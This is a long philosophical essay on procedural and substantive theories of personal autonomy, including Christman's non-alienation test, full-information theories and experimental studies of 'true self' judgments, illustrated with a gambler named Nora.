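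In *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy* (2005), Christman therefore changed the question to whether a person would feel deeply alienated from a trait if she reflected on it in light of how it developed. If she would not, she is autonomous relative to that trait. She can dislike the history without being alienated from the trait. For example, someone can think his parents were too strict and still accept the character their strictness gave him.

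Christman imagines a revolutionary who remains devoted to her cause only because people once kidnapped and tortured her, a memory she has suppressed. She may be wholehearted in her devotion and have no inclination to change. But Christman holds that if she would disown her devotion on learning where it came from, her autonomy is in question even before she learns this.

Non-alienation, in Christman's sense, means not feeling estranged from a trait on reflection. Alienation is much worse than doubt. The person feels bad about the trait and constricted by it, as though by an external force, and wants to reject it and resist its effects. Suppose Nora learned that the bookmaker had timed its messages for evenings when she was tired. If she were annoyed but still enjoyed her Saturdays, her desire to bet would remain autonomous. She might instead feel used and want to be rid of the desire.

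If Nora's spring resolution has faded and she now has no view about her betting, Frankfurt's later account counts her desire to bet as hers by default. On Christman's account, however, the dismay she would feel on reflection counts against the desire being hers tonight, provided that the dismay would be deep enough.

Christman thinks Dworkin's later view, on which a person needs only the capacity to reflect, is too weak because she might never use this capacity. If she would find some of her traits unacceptable if she reflected, but "continues blithely" to act on them, Christman would not call her autonomous. Using the capacity is not enough either, because an unwilling addict may understand his situation perfectly and be unable to change it. Christman therefore adds that a person must be able to alter the traits from which she feels alienated, though she need not be able to alter those she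 is content with.

Christman still rejects full identification as too strong, since it would disqualify people who regard their own inner conflicts with "ironic acceptance". Nora might think her betting a bit silly and wish she cared less about it, yet have no real desire to be different. Christman counts her as autonomous in this respect. His weaker standard rules out a desire that she would turn against.

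He restated the account in *The Politics of Persons* (2009). Quante (2012), in *Autonomous by default*, quotes its five conditions. They concern a person's basic organizing values and commitments, and the first two cover competence. She must be able to form effective intentions on the basis of the commitment in question, and she must have a general capacity to reflect critically on it and on the other basic things that motivate her. The remaining three cover authenticity:

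- She engages, hypothetically, in sustained critical reflection on the commitment, over a variety of conditions and in light of an adequate description of its history.
- She would not then feel and judge that it has no place in an acceptable story of her life, given the practical identity she has over time.
- No reflection-distorting factors constrain the reflection.

Reflection under a variety of conditions should reduce the problem of accidents that Christman conceded in 1993. If Nora would disown her betting only on days when her team had lost, her disapproval would be weak evidence about whether the desire is hers. The new wording also shifts the test from tonight's bet to the place of betting in her life.

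### What the test changes about a person

The revolutionary has not reflected on her devotion to the cause, does not remember the kidnapping, and may be frightened whenever she thinks about politics. To apply Christman's test, one supposes that she reflects, that she knows where her devotion came from, and that nothing guarantees the result in advance. Her values and other beliefs stay as they are. She examines one part of her character at a time while relying on the rest. Christman calls the test "purely subjective" and says that it does not imply accurate self-knowledge. To apply a full-information theory, one would also correct her mistakes about the cause, its enemies and its chances of success.

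These changes are modest, but two of them are hard to keep that way. Telling someone how she came to have a desire can also tell her a lot about the world. Suppose Nora thinks she can beat the bookmaker because its messages mention only customers who won. If she learns how she acquired this belief, she also gains a strong reason to doubt it. Christman does not require true beliefs, but an adequate history of Nora's desire would probably correct one of her most important false ones.

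The other difficulty concerns the distorting factors, which in Christman's 2005 list include drugs, torture and intimidation, but also an education that severely limits a person's chances to raise questions and reach independent conclusions. We can imagine Nora sober without changing who she is. It is much less clear how to imagine the subservient wife reflecting free from the influence of her education, since that might require a different childhood, which could have given her different values. We could avoid imagining a different woman by concluding that her education makes her fail the test, but then her own judgment would play no part in the verdict.

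Quante raises a related objection. Anyone who imagines a person's critical reflection must judge the result either by that person's own psychology or by general assumptions about what is reasonable. If the standard is her own psychology, she may not feel alienated when she ought to. A general standard would lose the connection with her personality and life history that the account was meant to provide.

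Christman mostly chooses the person's own psychology, which causes a problem in Beth's case. If she learned about the dean's scheme, she would judge it with the values the scheme gave her. She might be horrified, or she might be grateful to be rid of her hobbies. Weimer expects Christman's approach to have trouble with such cases because a person's present mental structure determines her hypothetical response. He thinks only Beth's actual history can properly distinguish her from Ann.

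Killmister partly defends Christman. In her example, Meredith's older partner says he would find her more attractive with larger breasts, and after reflection she decides to have surgery. Meredith may have absorbed sexist standards of beauty so thoroughly that she endorses the upbringing that taught them. But if those standards are only part of her outlook, she can compare them with her other values, and if she reconciles them, they have plausibly become her own. If other people instilled all her values, there is no earlier, uninfluenced Meredith to appeal to. Killmister still thinks Christman needs further conditions, because he never explains what counts as manipulation.

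This defence is more convincing about Meredith than about Beth, because Beth did have an earlier outlook and the dean destroyed it without her consent. In *Autonomy and Personal History*, Christman gives a general reason for leaving the matter to Beth's own judgment. For any process that supposedly subverts autonomy, he says, he can imagine someone who would autonomously want that process to form her choices. But Beth never chose to have her brain altered, and it is hard to see how her later gratitude could make up for that. The closer Christman's test stays to the actual person, the worse it is at detecting manipulation that has changed the person thoroughly.

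### People who never reflect

Christman's condition can also seem too easy to meet. The reviewer of his book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that it would allow people to be fully autonomous while living "in the deepest dogmatic slumber". Someone who never asked what a good life is could still meet the condition, so long as asking would not have alienated her from her life. The reviewer thinks autonomy requires at least some actual reflection. The reviewer adds that a hypothetical condition is in tension with a person's authority to speak for herself, since others could judge for her whether she is autonomous.

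Requiring actual reflection would make the account less hypothetical, but it would also exclude more people. Plenty of adults have never examined their religion, their marriage or their choice of football team. If that alone made them non-autonomous, only a thoughtful minority would be autonomous, which is the result Christman's political argument was meant to avoid. The demand for actual reflection is more persuasive when applied to a whole life than to any one desire. Nora might reasonably answer for her betting without ever having thought about it, provided she sometimes reflects on other things.

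Quante doubts that alienation is the right thing to look for. He complains that Christman moves between alienation and *deep* alienation and says too little about what lies between deep alienation and wholehearted approval. On reflection, Nora might mildly disapprove of her betting, regard it as unimportant or decide to leave the question open. Quante thinks all of these are compatible with autonomy. He argues that judging one's own trait harshly is itself an exercise of self-government, and that even deep alienation undermines autonomy only through its disruptive effects on the person. On his view, Nora's disapproval in spring would not show that her desire to bet is not autonomous. Someone would have to show that her conflict about it leaves her unable to evaluate her desires or act on her conclusions.

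He proposes that we presume people are autonomous until we have sufficient reason to doubt it in a particular case. He argues that we have no complete list of conditions for autonomy but can recognize particular threats to it, and that our practice of treating one another as autonomous ultimately rests on trust. An assistant following this proposal would take Nora at her word each Saturday, without testing her desire, unless it had a specific reason for doubt, such as slurred messages at three in the morning or evidence that somebody was pressuring her.

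Quante's default seems right as a rule about who has to prove what, and it answers much of the worry about making people's autonomy depend on speculation. It is less helpful once a challenge has begun. If the assistant discovers that the bookmaker deliberately targeted Nora when she was tired, it has to decide whether the discovery defeats the presumption, and this is hard to do without asking how she would regard the desire if she knew. Quante grants that an account of autonomy needs counterfactual elements. His default reduces how often we must consider a hypothetical Nora, but we still have to do so in hard cases.

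### A mild idealization with a limited use

By the definitions used so far, Christman's test is counterfactual and idealizes a little. The imagined person knows something true that the actual person may not know, and she thinks without certain interferences. In these respects she differs only in degree from a fully idealized person. One could gradually give her more information, and Christman's requirement that she learn only about a trait's history does not set a perfectly sharp limit.

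However, Christman's use of her answer differs in kind from full idealization. His hypothetical Nora can only accept or disown a trait that the real Nora already has. If she accepts it, the desire that counts is still the real Nora's, and it still reflects her ignorance about odds and margins. If she disowns it, the test doesn't supply a replacement.

Christman's account thus supports the second half of step 2 in the original argument, the requirement that a desire be able to survive reflection, and it gives step 4 a fairly weak meaning. To respect Nora's autonomous will, the assistant may have to consider how she would regard her betting if she knew its history. If it has good reason to think she would be appalled, it can conclude that the desire to bet does not express her autonomous will. But it has not learned what she would rather do with the money, or whether she would want an assistant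 to refuse her.

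## How far can reflection be improved before its verdict stops being the person's own?

Christman's test lets Nora keep most of her mistakes, and Frankfurt and Dworkin are at least as lenient. All three give *procedural accounts*, which set conditions on how a person forms or holds her desires but not on what she desires. Other philosophers doubt that a person who meets these conditions governs herself if she can't tell what is worth wanting, or if other people have taught her to want very little, however content she is.

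### Being able to see what matters

One stricter approach requires *reasons-responsiveness*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this means that a person governs herself only if her motives, or the mental processes behind them, respond to a wide enough range of reasons for and against what she is doing. The philosophers usually cited as examples are Susan Wolf, and John Martin Fischer with Mark Ravizza, though they wrote mainly about freedom and moral responsibility. Suppose Nora would place tonight's bet even if her rent were due tomorrow and she had only $50 left. If no consideration of this kind could stop her, she would fail the requirement, even if she were delighted with her betting.

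The encyclopedia suggests two reasons why this might be a failure of *self*-government, and not just governing oneself badly. The first is that doing something poorly enough may amount to not doing it at all. The second, which is more convincing, concerns what a person authorizes. If Nora approves of betting because she thinks it adds to her savings, and it actually drains them, then in one sense she has not authorized what she is doing.

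Knutzen (2020), in *The Trouble with Formal Views of Autonomy*, defends *normative-capacity* accounts, on which an autonomous person must be able to recognize and respond to the values and reasons that really bear on her choices. Such accounts don't rule out any particular choice. Knutzen imagines one theory on which Adam and Eve are autonomous only as long as they leave the fruit alone, and another on which they are autonomous if they can appreciate the reasons for and against eating it. He favors the second kind of theory, on which they could eat the fruit autonomously.

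Knutzen's main argument concerns paternalism and uses the example of a precocious seven-year-old, a stranger to you, who wants to do something dangerous. You would have some reason to let her go ahead if she had a settled outlook that was genuinely her own. You would have a stronger reason if she were sensitive to the considerations that matter to the choice. Knutzen infers that this sensitivity is the main thing that protects adults from interference, because it makes them responsible for how their choices turn out. The example is persuasive, but a procedural theorist can partly accommodate it, since most procedural accounts already include a competence condition. The disagreement is over whether competence must include a grasp of what is really valuable.

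Knutzen argues that if ignorance of facts can reduce autonomy, so can ignorance about value. In an example he takes from Michael McKenna, Tal gives his sick friend Daphne a mislabelled medicine and poisons her. McKenna thinks Tal acts autonomously, since he follows his own principle of trying to help. Knutzen replies that Tal's real aim was to help Daphne, not merely to try, and that his ignorance kept him from doing so. Ignorance about value seems similar. Someone who knows exactly what smoking does to her lungs, but doesn't realize that this gives her a reason to stop, seems just as blind as someone who has never heard of the risk.

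Knutzen does not consider one reply to this. Tal's mistake matters because of something Tal cares about, so correcting it would help him do what he was already trying to do, whereas correcting a person's values would change what she is trying to do. That seems a principled reason to treat the two kinds of ignorance differently, at least for someone who has values but has some of them wrong. It is less helpful with Knutzen's smoker, who sees no reasons of this kind at all.

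### Does this reserve autonomy for lives the theorist approves of?

Christman and Dworkin both resist these stricter conditions. O'Shea collects and answers their objections in *Autonomy and Orthonomy*, arguing that self-rule requires the capacity for right rule, or "orthonomy", as Philip Pettit and Michael Smith call it. Besides his worry about confusing self-government with being smart, Christman objects that if autonomy required correct reasoning by objective standards, we would all sometimes lack it. Dworkin distrusts any theory on which all good things go together, so that the autonomous person is also virtuous, rational and free of neurosis. Both worry that the theorist will write her own idea of a good life into the definition of autonomy, and then conclude that people who live differently don't govern themselves.

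O'Shea answers that an ideal of character can be demanding, as long as some people can come close to it. That is fair, but a theory of autonomy that excludes most people has a serious fault if we want to use it to decide whose choices to respect.

The more fundamental objection is that Nora isn't governing herself if reasons she never chose and may not accept determine whether she is autonomous. O'Shea points out that procedural accounts face a milder form of the same problem. Christman's, for example, rules out manifestly inconsistent beliefs even for someone who doesn't care about consistency. O'Shea also cites John Stuart Mill's case of a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge. Mill thought that if there is no time to warn the man, stopping him doesn't really infringe his liberty, because he does not want to fall into the river. So even Mill thought that whether the man is free depends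 partly on facts outside his mind. O'Shea adds that a person uses her own abilities to respond to a reason, even one she didn't create, and that this is quite unlike obeying another person's will.

Knutzen has a better answer for the political use of autonomy. He thinks people have the right to decide if they have the capacity, whether or not they use it well, so they can exercise that right even in foolish choices. He also sees no need to set a high threshold for the capacity. This is close to Feinberg's view that minimal competence is enough, and it meets most of Christman's concern.

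This answers only part of the objection, because someone still has to distinguish a person who lacks the capacity from one who has it and chooses badly. We can test whether Nora understands odds by asking her to work some out. It is much harder to test whether she can appreciate what is worth doing with a Saturday. Someone who thinks betting is worthless will be tempted to treat her fondness for it as evidence that she can't, and it's not obvious what independent evidence could show that she can.

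### Deference and domination

Other accounts concern how a person relates to other people. *A Reason-First Approach to Personal Autonomy* (Knutzen 2020) compares these accounts using the most widely discussed case, Thomas Hill's deferential wife. She buys the clothes her husband prefers, invites the guests he wants to see, and tends not to form interests or ideals of her own. No law or threat forces her to do this, and she is proud to serve him. On Dworkin's view she can be autonomous, because she freely chooses to defer. Paul Benson and Andrea Westlund think she is not. In his later work, Benson holds that autonomy requires a sense of one's own worth, and Westlund holds that it requires being prepared to answer for one's commitments when others question them.

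Marina Oshana focuses more on a person's actual social position. On her relational account, a person under another's domination is not autonomous, so even a contented slave lacks autonomy. Natalie Stoljar defends a substantive account by appealing to what she calls the feminist intuition, that preferences shaped by oppressive norms of femininity cannot be autonomous.

These theories demand more than Christman's does, but in one respect they idealize less. Whether somebody dominates Nora and whether she has a sense of her own worth are facts about the actual Nora, so nobody needs to imagine how she would think under better conditions. The theories do, however, make her own approval less decisive. If Oshana is right about the slave, no reflection, however good, could make him autonomous while he remains a slave. This is plausible if "autonomy" means how far a person controls her life, but less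 plausible if it means whether a particular desire is hers, since the slave's love of music may be as much his own as anyone's.

### The fox, the grapes and injustice

Oppression can also change what people want. Jon Elster introduced the term *adaptive preference* with the fable of a fox who wants some grapes, finds he can't reach them and stops wanting them, perhaps by convincing himself that they are sour. Enoch (2020) argues in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I* that people apply the term too loosely. A fox who still believes the grapes are sweet but eats something else has merely taken his second-best option. If he gives up because the climb is dangerous, he has only learned that getting the grapes is riskier than he thought. His preference is adaptive only if he has come to think he wouldn't want the grapes even if he could have them.

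Enoch finds something irrational in the fox's change of preference. The fox stopped wanting the grapes because wanting them was painful, which has no bearing on how good they are. This is a little like believing that the number of stars is even because someone has offered you money to believe it. But Enoch denies that this makes the preference any less the fox's own, since we all acquire some preferences in ways that have little to do with reasons.

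Enoch thinks a different case is more serious. A woman grows up in a society where women commonly go hungry so that their husbands and sons can eat more than they need. She does the same, approves of doing it, and has no contrary desire at any level. Frankfurt's theory counts her as autonomous because her desires don't conflict. Enoch argues that Christman's test, which had similar trouble with Beth, must also count her as autonomous if the oppression goes deep enough. He thinks the completeness of her approval makes her less autonomous.

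Enoch denies that the problem is what she wants, even though it is so clearly bad for her. Another woman might make the same sacrifice purely out of love, in a place where nobody expected it, and her choice could be autonomous. A desire can also be good without being the person's own. If Nora's sister secretly drugged her to make her hate betting, Nora might be better off, but her new aversion would be her sister's work.

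Enoch therefore looks at what caused the preference. He holds that a preference has an *autonomy deficit* if an injustice to the person shaped it in the appropriate way. The fox's preference has no such deficit, because nobody wronged him. It would have one if the grapes were his by right and Aesop had put them out of reach for the sake of a story. An injustice can also lead to a preference without creating a deficit. If kidnappers lock someone in a room with a piano and he comes to love playing it, Enoch thinks this love can be fully his own, because the injustice of the kidnapping was incidental to it. The deficit is greater when the injustice is more serious or played a larger part. A preference with a deficit can still become the person's own later, perhaps if she understands where it came from and endorses it anyway.

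Enoch uses "non-alienation" to mean that a person's life matches their deep commitments. Unlike Christman's notion, it doesn't depend on whether the person would feel estranged. The hungry woman's commitment is deep, but Enoch doubts that it is really hers, because she has it only as a result of others wronging her.

Enoch's account needs a theory of justice, and if that theory is expansive, many of our preferences will be less than fully autonomous. He accepts this as a sad but plausible result. It is harder to explain why injustice in particular should matter. Enoch allows that if poverty has taught someone to want very little, and neither injustice nor inner conflict is involved, the preference may have no deficit at all. But if a drought and an unjust landlord have exactly the same effect on a person, it's hard to see why the drought should leave her wants more her own. Knutzen similarly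 argues that false information reduces a person's autonomy equally whether it comes from a liar or from an accident. Enoch's theory is better at explaining how others have wronged someone than at showing which of her desires are her own.

Nora's desire to bet has a deficit if the bookmaker wronged her by sending messages when she was tired. But finding that deficit would not reveal another desire that is truly hers. Enoch says that oppression may have left the hungry woman with no possible life that is really her own. He also holds that a deficit alone does not settle whether anyone may interfere.

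### The fully informed self

*Full-information theories* describe what a person's improved self would want, but they are theories of what is *good* for her, not of autonomy. Sobel's *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009) explains why people who base a person's good on her own attitudes often adopt these theories. A woman may desperately want to marry her high school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible and the marriage would fail. Getting what she wants would not benefit her, so it is tempting to say that what would benefit her is what she would want if she knew better.

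Richard Brandt developed a theory of this kind in 1979, and Peter Railton another in 1986. For Railton, a person's good is what he would want himself to want or pursue if he considered his actual situation with full and vivid information and no errors of reasoning. The informed self chooses for the actual self, whose needs may differ from its own. A Nora who knew everything about football might want to bet heavily, since she could spot the bookmaker's mistakes, but she wouldn't advise the real Nora to do so, because the real Nora can't spot them.

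David Enoch, in an earlier paper on idealization (2005), asked what entitles these theorists to improve the person. We make sure that a watch has a good battery, he noted, because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the watch's reading *made* it the right time, we would have no reason to prefer a working watch. Likewise, if a person's wants make things good for her, it is unclear why her uninformed wants shouldn't do so. According to Shemmer's *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (2011), James Griffin avoids the difficulty by holding that it is reasonable to desire only what is already good. But on that view, the informed self would be at most a reliable guide to Nora's good, and her wants would not be what makes anything good for her. Sobel's sweetheart example suggests another answer. The woman wants a happy marriage with this man, and more information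 would show her that she can't have one.

Connie Rosati raised two objections in 1995, which Norlin (1995) sets out in a review. The first is that a person's informed self may be a stranger to her. To grasp everything about her options, the informed self may need emotional capacities that the real person lacks. For example, suppose a woman freely tells her friends about their faults. To know how much this hurts them, her informed self must be able to empathize with them, and will probably want her to stop. If the woman herself has no such empathy, it is unclear why she should care what her informed self wants. Rosati compares this to telling someone who hates chocolate to order a chocolate pie because an imaginary, chocolate-obsessed version of her wants it.

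Rosati also doubts that anyone could occupy the required standpoint. Fully appreciating a life of sympathetic attention to others takes a different kind of personality from fully appreciating a life of stubborn insensitivity. A being who could appreciate both would have to change personality so completely that it would have no stable character with which to prefer either life. Norlin reasonably objects that this shows only that such a being is very hard to imagine.

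Sobel (1994) raises a related problem in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* and calls the whole approach "unworkable". A person can learn some things about a life only by living it. If the informed self lived all of a person's possible lives one after another, she would bring memories of the earlier lives to each later one, and so could not learn what it is like for someone who has known nothing else. If she instead forgot each life before starting the next, someone would have to combine the judgments she made along the way, which may conflict.

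Gwern's essay attributes much of the force of Sobel's argument to the assumption that the informed self must never err. Stephen Campbell drops that assumption and compares lives in pairs, hoping for a ranking that is accurate but not perfectly precise. Anton Tupa denies that we must adopt the viewpoint of the person living a life to assess it. These replies do a lot to answer Sobel, since we already make rough comparisons of this kind when we choose careers.

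They do less to answer the objection that the informed self is a stranger. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, responds to this objection by counting a person's ideals as part of what motivates her. If Nora already wishes she were more considerate, a more considerate Nora is less of a stranger to her. But this does not help with improvements she has never wished for. Rosati's own standard is more modest: what a person would care about in ordinary good conditions, free of emotional distress and aware of the information available to her.

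Even if all these problems had solutions, a full-information theory would tell us what is good for Nora. Acting on that theory might still fail to respect her autonomy, because people can autonomously choose things that are bad for them.

### What Nora's betting costs

Suppose that Nora stakes $50 every week and the house margin is 5%, meaning that she loses 5% of what she stakes on average. A typical bet might give her an even chance of getting back $95, including her stake, for an average loss of $2.50. Over a year she stakes $2,600 and loses $130 on average. With bets like these, she has about one chance in three of finishing the year ahead, and less than one in a hundred of losing more than $1,000.

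Now suppose that Nora's app shows how much she has staked over the year, and she misreads the total as her losses. She believes that betting costs her thousands, and she wants to quit for that reason alone. Tonight she has the urge to bet, but she wants her desire to save to prevail. If we go by what she endorses, her autonomous will is against the bet. But if we correct her mistake, she may lose her only objection, since she would gladly pay the actual cost, $2.50 a week, for a more exciting Saturday. Idealization would then favor the urge she now wants to resist.

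We can improve even the better-informed Nora further, so hers may not be the verdict to trust. Suppose also that if she carries on, her stakes will creep up to $200 a week, at an expected cost of $520 a year, and that she would think this too much.

| Conditions of reflection | Nora's probable verdict |
| --- | --- |
| Her attitudes as they are | Against betting |
| A calm quarter of an hour, with her beliefs unchanged | Against, because she still thinks she loses thousands |
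| The same, with the correct figure for her losses | In favor |
| The same, with a true forecast of her future stakes | Against |
| Full and vivid knowledge of every way she could spend her weekends | Unknown, since it may require tastes she doesn't have |

Nora's verdict has changed twice and could change again, though nobody has given her false information or bad reasoning. Someone who wanted a particular answer could get it by choosing where to stop her reflection. Rosati's ordinary good conditions narrow that choice but don't settle it, because it is debatable whether the forecast counts as information available to Nora.

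Some stopping points are still better than others. Nora objects to betting because of what it costs, so the correct figure and the forecast both bear on a question she is already asking. Giving her a new love of hiking, or a new indifference to football, would change the question, and the verdict would be someone else's. As a rough limit, we can correct the beliefs on which her own attitudes depend and the verdict will still be hers, but we can't replace what she cares about. Christman's minimal test stays within this limit, but full information may not.

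Even within the limit, the verdict is only a prediction until Nora reaches it herself. Tonight she still wants to quit. If someone shows her the correct figure, she may decide to keep betting, or she may discover that the money was not her only reason for wanting to quit.

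## Does a person's reflective judgment speak for her better than her desires do?

Improving the conditions under which Nora reflects is worthwhile only if her reflective judgment speaks for her better than her urge to bet does. Irving Thalberg and Marilyn Friedman both doubted that higher-order attitudes, a person's attitudes toward her own desires, have this authority. In *Hierarchical Analyses of Unfree Action* (1978), Thalberg asked why people seem less free when they act on desires that come from childhood conditioning, brainwashing or addiction. But conditioning can also produce higher-order attitudes. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of Thalberg and Friedman's objection, oppression may distort a person's judgments about herself as much as her everyday decisions.

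Suppose Daniel grew up in a church that taught him sex between men is a sin. He is attracted to men, wishes he weren't, and wants his desire to obey the church to be the one that moves him. He is much like Frankfurt's unwilling addict. On Frankfurt's 1971 account, Daniel's attraction is external to him, and he would have the will he wants if his desire to obey the church prevailed. Watson's theory gives a similar result if Daniel sincerely judges that celibacy is best. Yet Daniel learned to disapprove of himself from people who condemned men like him. Anyone who treats his second-order desire as his real will is siding with those people, and it would be odd to call this deference to Daniel.

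We shouldn't trust Daniel's attraction just because it is a first-order desire, since upbringing shapes those desires too. Martin (2024) describes a long-standing feminist argument that gendered socialization makes women's desires fit patriarchal demands. A woman might unreflectively want to please men but, on reflection, want to be rid of that desire. Many people who trust Daniel's desire over his reflective judgment would favor this woman's reflective judgment.

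The philosopher Joshua Knobe has discussed a real case like Daniel's, that of Mark Pierpont, an "ex-gay" campaigner. The Dish's *The True Self* (2011) quotes Knobe's suggestion that people's view of who Pierpont really is will depend on whether they think a gay life is worth living. It also quotes a reply from Noah Millman, who would bet that Pierpont himself sees the real Pierpont as the one in conflict. In Millman's view the desires and the repression "both come from him." This seems right as a description, but it doesn't help a friend answer when such a man asks for advice, because the man can't act on both sides of the conflict at once.

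### Jude and Huckleberry Finn

Christman illustrates the case against views like his own with an example from Thomas Hardy's novel *Jude the Obscure*. Jude loves his cousin Sue, but his Christian upbringing makes him feel that he must be faithful to his estranged wife, Arabella. He breaks into a cold sweat at the thought of Sue leaving, and he is jealous when he sees her with another man. But when he reflects on these feelings, he mistakes them for platonic concern for a relative. His reflection also alienates him from his love. He acts authentically only later, when he lets that love move him.

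In *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003), Nomy Arpaly discusses Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that he is wronging Jim's owner. Huck resolves to turn Jim in but can't do it when he gets the chance, and he concludes that he is weak and wicked. Arpaly thinks he deserves moral credit because his time with Jim has taught him to see Jim as a fellow human being, and this moves him even though it isn't part of his explicit moral thinking.

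Jude is wrong about what he feels, whereas Huck is wrong about morality. More accurate introspection would help Jude but do little for Huck, who could describe his reluctance perfectly and still condemn it.

These examples show that a considered judgment can be a bad guide, but they are weaker evidence that the desires it opposes are more authentic. Jude's cold sweats don't show that a desire is authentic, since an unwilling addict has them too. Huck's reluctance is admirable because Jim's freedom matters. But Arpaly is asking whether Huck deserves praise, and a motive can deserve praise even if it is no more truly his own than his conscience is. Readers may also find it easy to say who Jude and Huck really are because they already favor love over a dead marriage and freedom over slavery.

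### How well people know their own minds

Jude's mistake is common. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to choose among four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but none mentioned position when explaining their choices. Psychologists call this confabulation, which means sincerely giving an explanation one has unknowingly made up.

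Christman collects other findings of this kind. People tend to credit themselves for good outcomes and blame circumstances for bad ones (the self-serving attribution bias). They look for flaws in unflattering evidence and search their memories selectively for signs of desirable traits. According to cognitive dissonance theory, they also tend to accept claims that fit their picture of themselves and resist those that upset it, whatever the evidence. Nora might credit her wins to her knowledge of football and blame her losses on referees. She could then calmly approve of her betting because she misremembers her record.

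Christman accepts that if autonomy required accurate reflection on our motives, most of us would systematically fall short of it. But much of this evidence concerns the causes of people's behavior, and someone can be wrong about why she wants something without being wrong that she wants it. The shoppers knew which pair of stockings they had picked, even though they didn't know why. Nora might say that she resolved to quit because of the money, when in fact a remark of her sister's had stung her, but she would still have wanted to quit. The findings are more of a problem for Christman's own test, because Nora is likely to be wrong about how she came to like betting, so whoever applies the test can't simply ask her.

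Reflecting on an attitude can also change it. In another of Christman's examples, a woman tells her longtime partner at breakfast that she has been reconsidering the value of their relationship. Even if she has decided that she is more committed than ever, the news may badly shake their bond. Similarly, a person may care less about a project after spending an hour asking whether it is worthwhile. Under a counterfactual test, that loss of interest would count against her original commitment, but the commitment may have been entirely her own until she started to question it.

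### Where observers locate the true self

If Nora's reports are unreliable, other people might try to work out what she really wants. Several experiments suggest that these people's own values will influence their answer.

Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) tested whether people see another person's "true self" in whatever they themselves think is good. In the first study, 130 people read short descriptions of someone who had changed, such as a deadbeat father who became loving or a loving father who became a deadbeat. They then said whether the change came from the person's true self (defined as the deepest, most essential aspect of someone's being), from the person's "surface self" (things learned from society or other people), or from neither. They were more likely to choose the true self when the change was for the better. In the second study, 201 people rated changes that fitted either liberal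 or conservative values, and tended to see the true self in changes that fitted their own politics.

Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated both studies with 803 Americans. Each participant in the first study read about four good changes, four bad ones and four morally neutral ones. On average, they attributed 2.72 of the good changes to the true self, compared with 2.14 of the bad ones and 1.46 of the neutral ones. The difference was especially large for alcoholism. About 65% of participants who read about a change for the better attributed it to the person's true self, compared with about 35% of those who read about a change for the worse.

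The effect was smaller than in the original first study, and it did not appear in every case. Participants were no more likely to see the true self in someone who became a better romantic partner than in someone who became a worse one. The pattern reversed for bosses, with about 59% of participants attributing a change for the worse to the true self and about 44% attributing a change for the better to it. The general tendency held, but participants still attributed more than half of the bad changes to the true self.

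The effect was much larger in the second study than in the original. Participants used a nine-point scale to rate how much each change was due to the person's true self emerging.

| Participants | Changes toward liberal values | Changes toward conservative values |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Liberals (414 people) | 6.11 | 4.89 |
| Conservatives (218 people) | 5.57 | 6.63 |

The liberal changes included a greedy person becoming generous, which many conservatives would also welcome, so the comparison may understate how much people's values matter. The conservative changes included a person going from homosexuality to heterosexuality, which bears on Daniel's case. Liberals and conservatives who met him might reach opposite conclusions about his deeper will even if they agreed on every fact about his psychology.

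Newman and colleagues' third study came even closer to Daniel's case, because it examined whether people assign feelings or beliefs to the true self. Strohminger, Knobe and Newman report in *The True Self* that the answer depended on whether participants thought the feeling or the belief was good. Lee and Feldman did not repeat this study, partly because it dealt with religion, a sensitive subject on which American attitudes are changing fast. Strohminger and colleagues also review evidence that misanthropes, and people in Russia, Singapore and Colombia, believe the true self is good.

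Knobe's *Second-Order Desires Are Not What Matters* (2024) challenges Frankfurt's view. Knobe describes Sandra, who craves heroin but wishes she didn't. Most people think the craving is not part of her true self, and philosophers have usually explained this by saying that she rejects it. In a reversed case, Sandra is disgusted by heroin but wishes she weren't, because her friends all use it and she wants to fit in. People tend to see the disgust as part of her true self, even though she rejects it. Knobe also describes a student who longs to study one subject but concludes, whenever she thinks about it, that she ought to study another. According to Knobe, when neither option seems better, most people see the longing as part of her true self.

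These findings don't show that Frankfurt's theory is false, because they concern how people use the idea of a true self, and people may use it badly. Participants in a discussion at Cognition and Culture's *'True self' Journal Club* also questioned how much morality has to do with the idea, since a person can prize something without regarding it as morally good. But the findings do somewhat weaken Frankfurt's example of the unwilling addict. If readers would feel that the craving was alien simply because they think addiction is bad, their reaction is poor evidence that the addict's second-order volitions make the craving alien.

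When people try to infer another person's deeper will, their own values may influence what they find. Someone who thinks gambling is a waste of life will easily see the real Nora in the woman who wanted to quit. Someone who thinks a small bet is harmless fun may see the real Nora in the woman who enjoys her Saturdays, and put her resolution down to her sister's nagging. Each could sincerely believe they were deferring to Nora. Even the judgment that she is being weak tonight may not be neutral. *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment* (Newman, De Freitas and Knobe, 2014) lists weakness of will among the things that people judge differently depending on their moral views.

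Knobe's reversed case suggests a way to check for this. Suppose Nora had resolved in spring to loosen up and join her friends' bets, and tonight felt a strong reluctance to do so. An observer who trusts her resolution when it is against betting, but trusts her reluctance when the resolution is in favor, is probably relying on his own view of gambling. The check won't catch every bias, but it is easy to do. Participants in the experiments also knew almost nothing about the people they judged. Someone who has known Nora for years has more evidence about her and may rely less on their own values. This is also a reason to ask Nora what she wants rather than imagine what she would want, since she can correct an observer's mistakes.

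### What could give reflection its authority back?

A common response to Thalberg and Friedman is to add conditions on how a person reflects, as Christman does. This helps if Daniel's church punished children for asking questions, since his disapproval of himself might then not count. But it also requires us to decide which kinds of upbringing distort a person's judgment, and observers disagree about what is indoctrination and what is sound moral education. If they decide by asking whether they like the resulting values, their bias affects how they judge Daniel's childhood instead of how they judge his desires.

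We can at least reject the sweeping objection that any attitude learned from other people is suspect. Copp points out in *Autonomy and the Social Construction of Values* that without the influence of our culture, families and friends, we might have no values. A child doesn't autonomously choose her values, but socialization makes her capable of governing herself by them. Daniel's conscience can therefore be his own even though a church taught it to him. But Copp's point applies equally to someone brought up to accept gay relationships, so we can't use it to determine whose upbringing went wrong.

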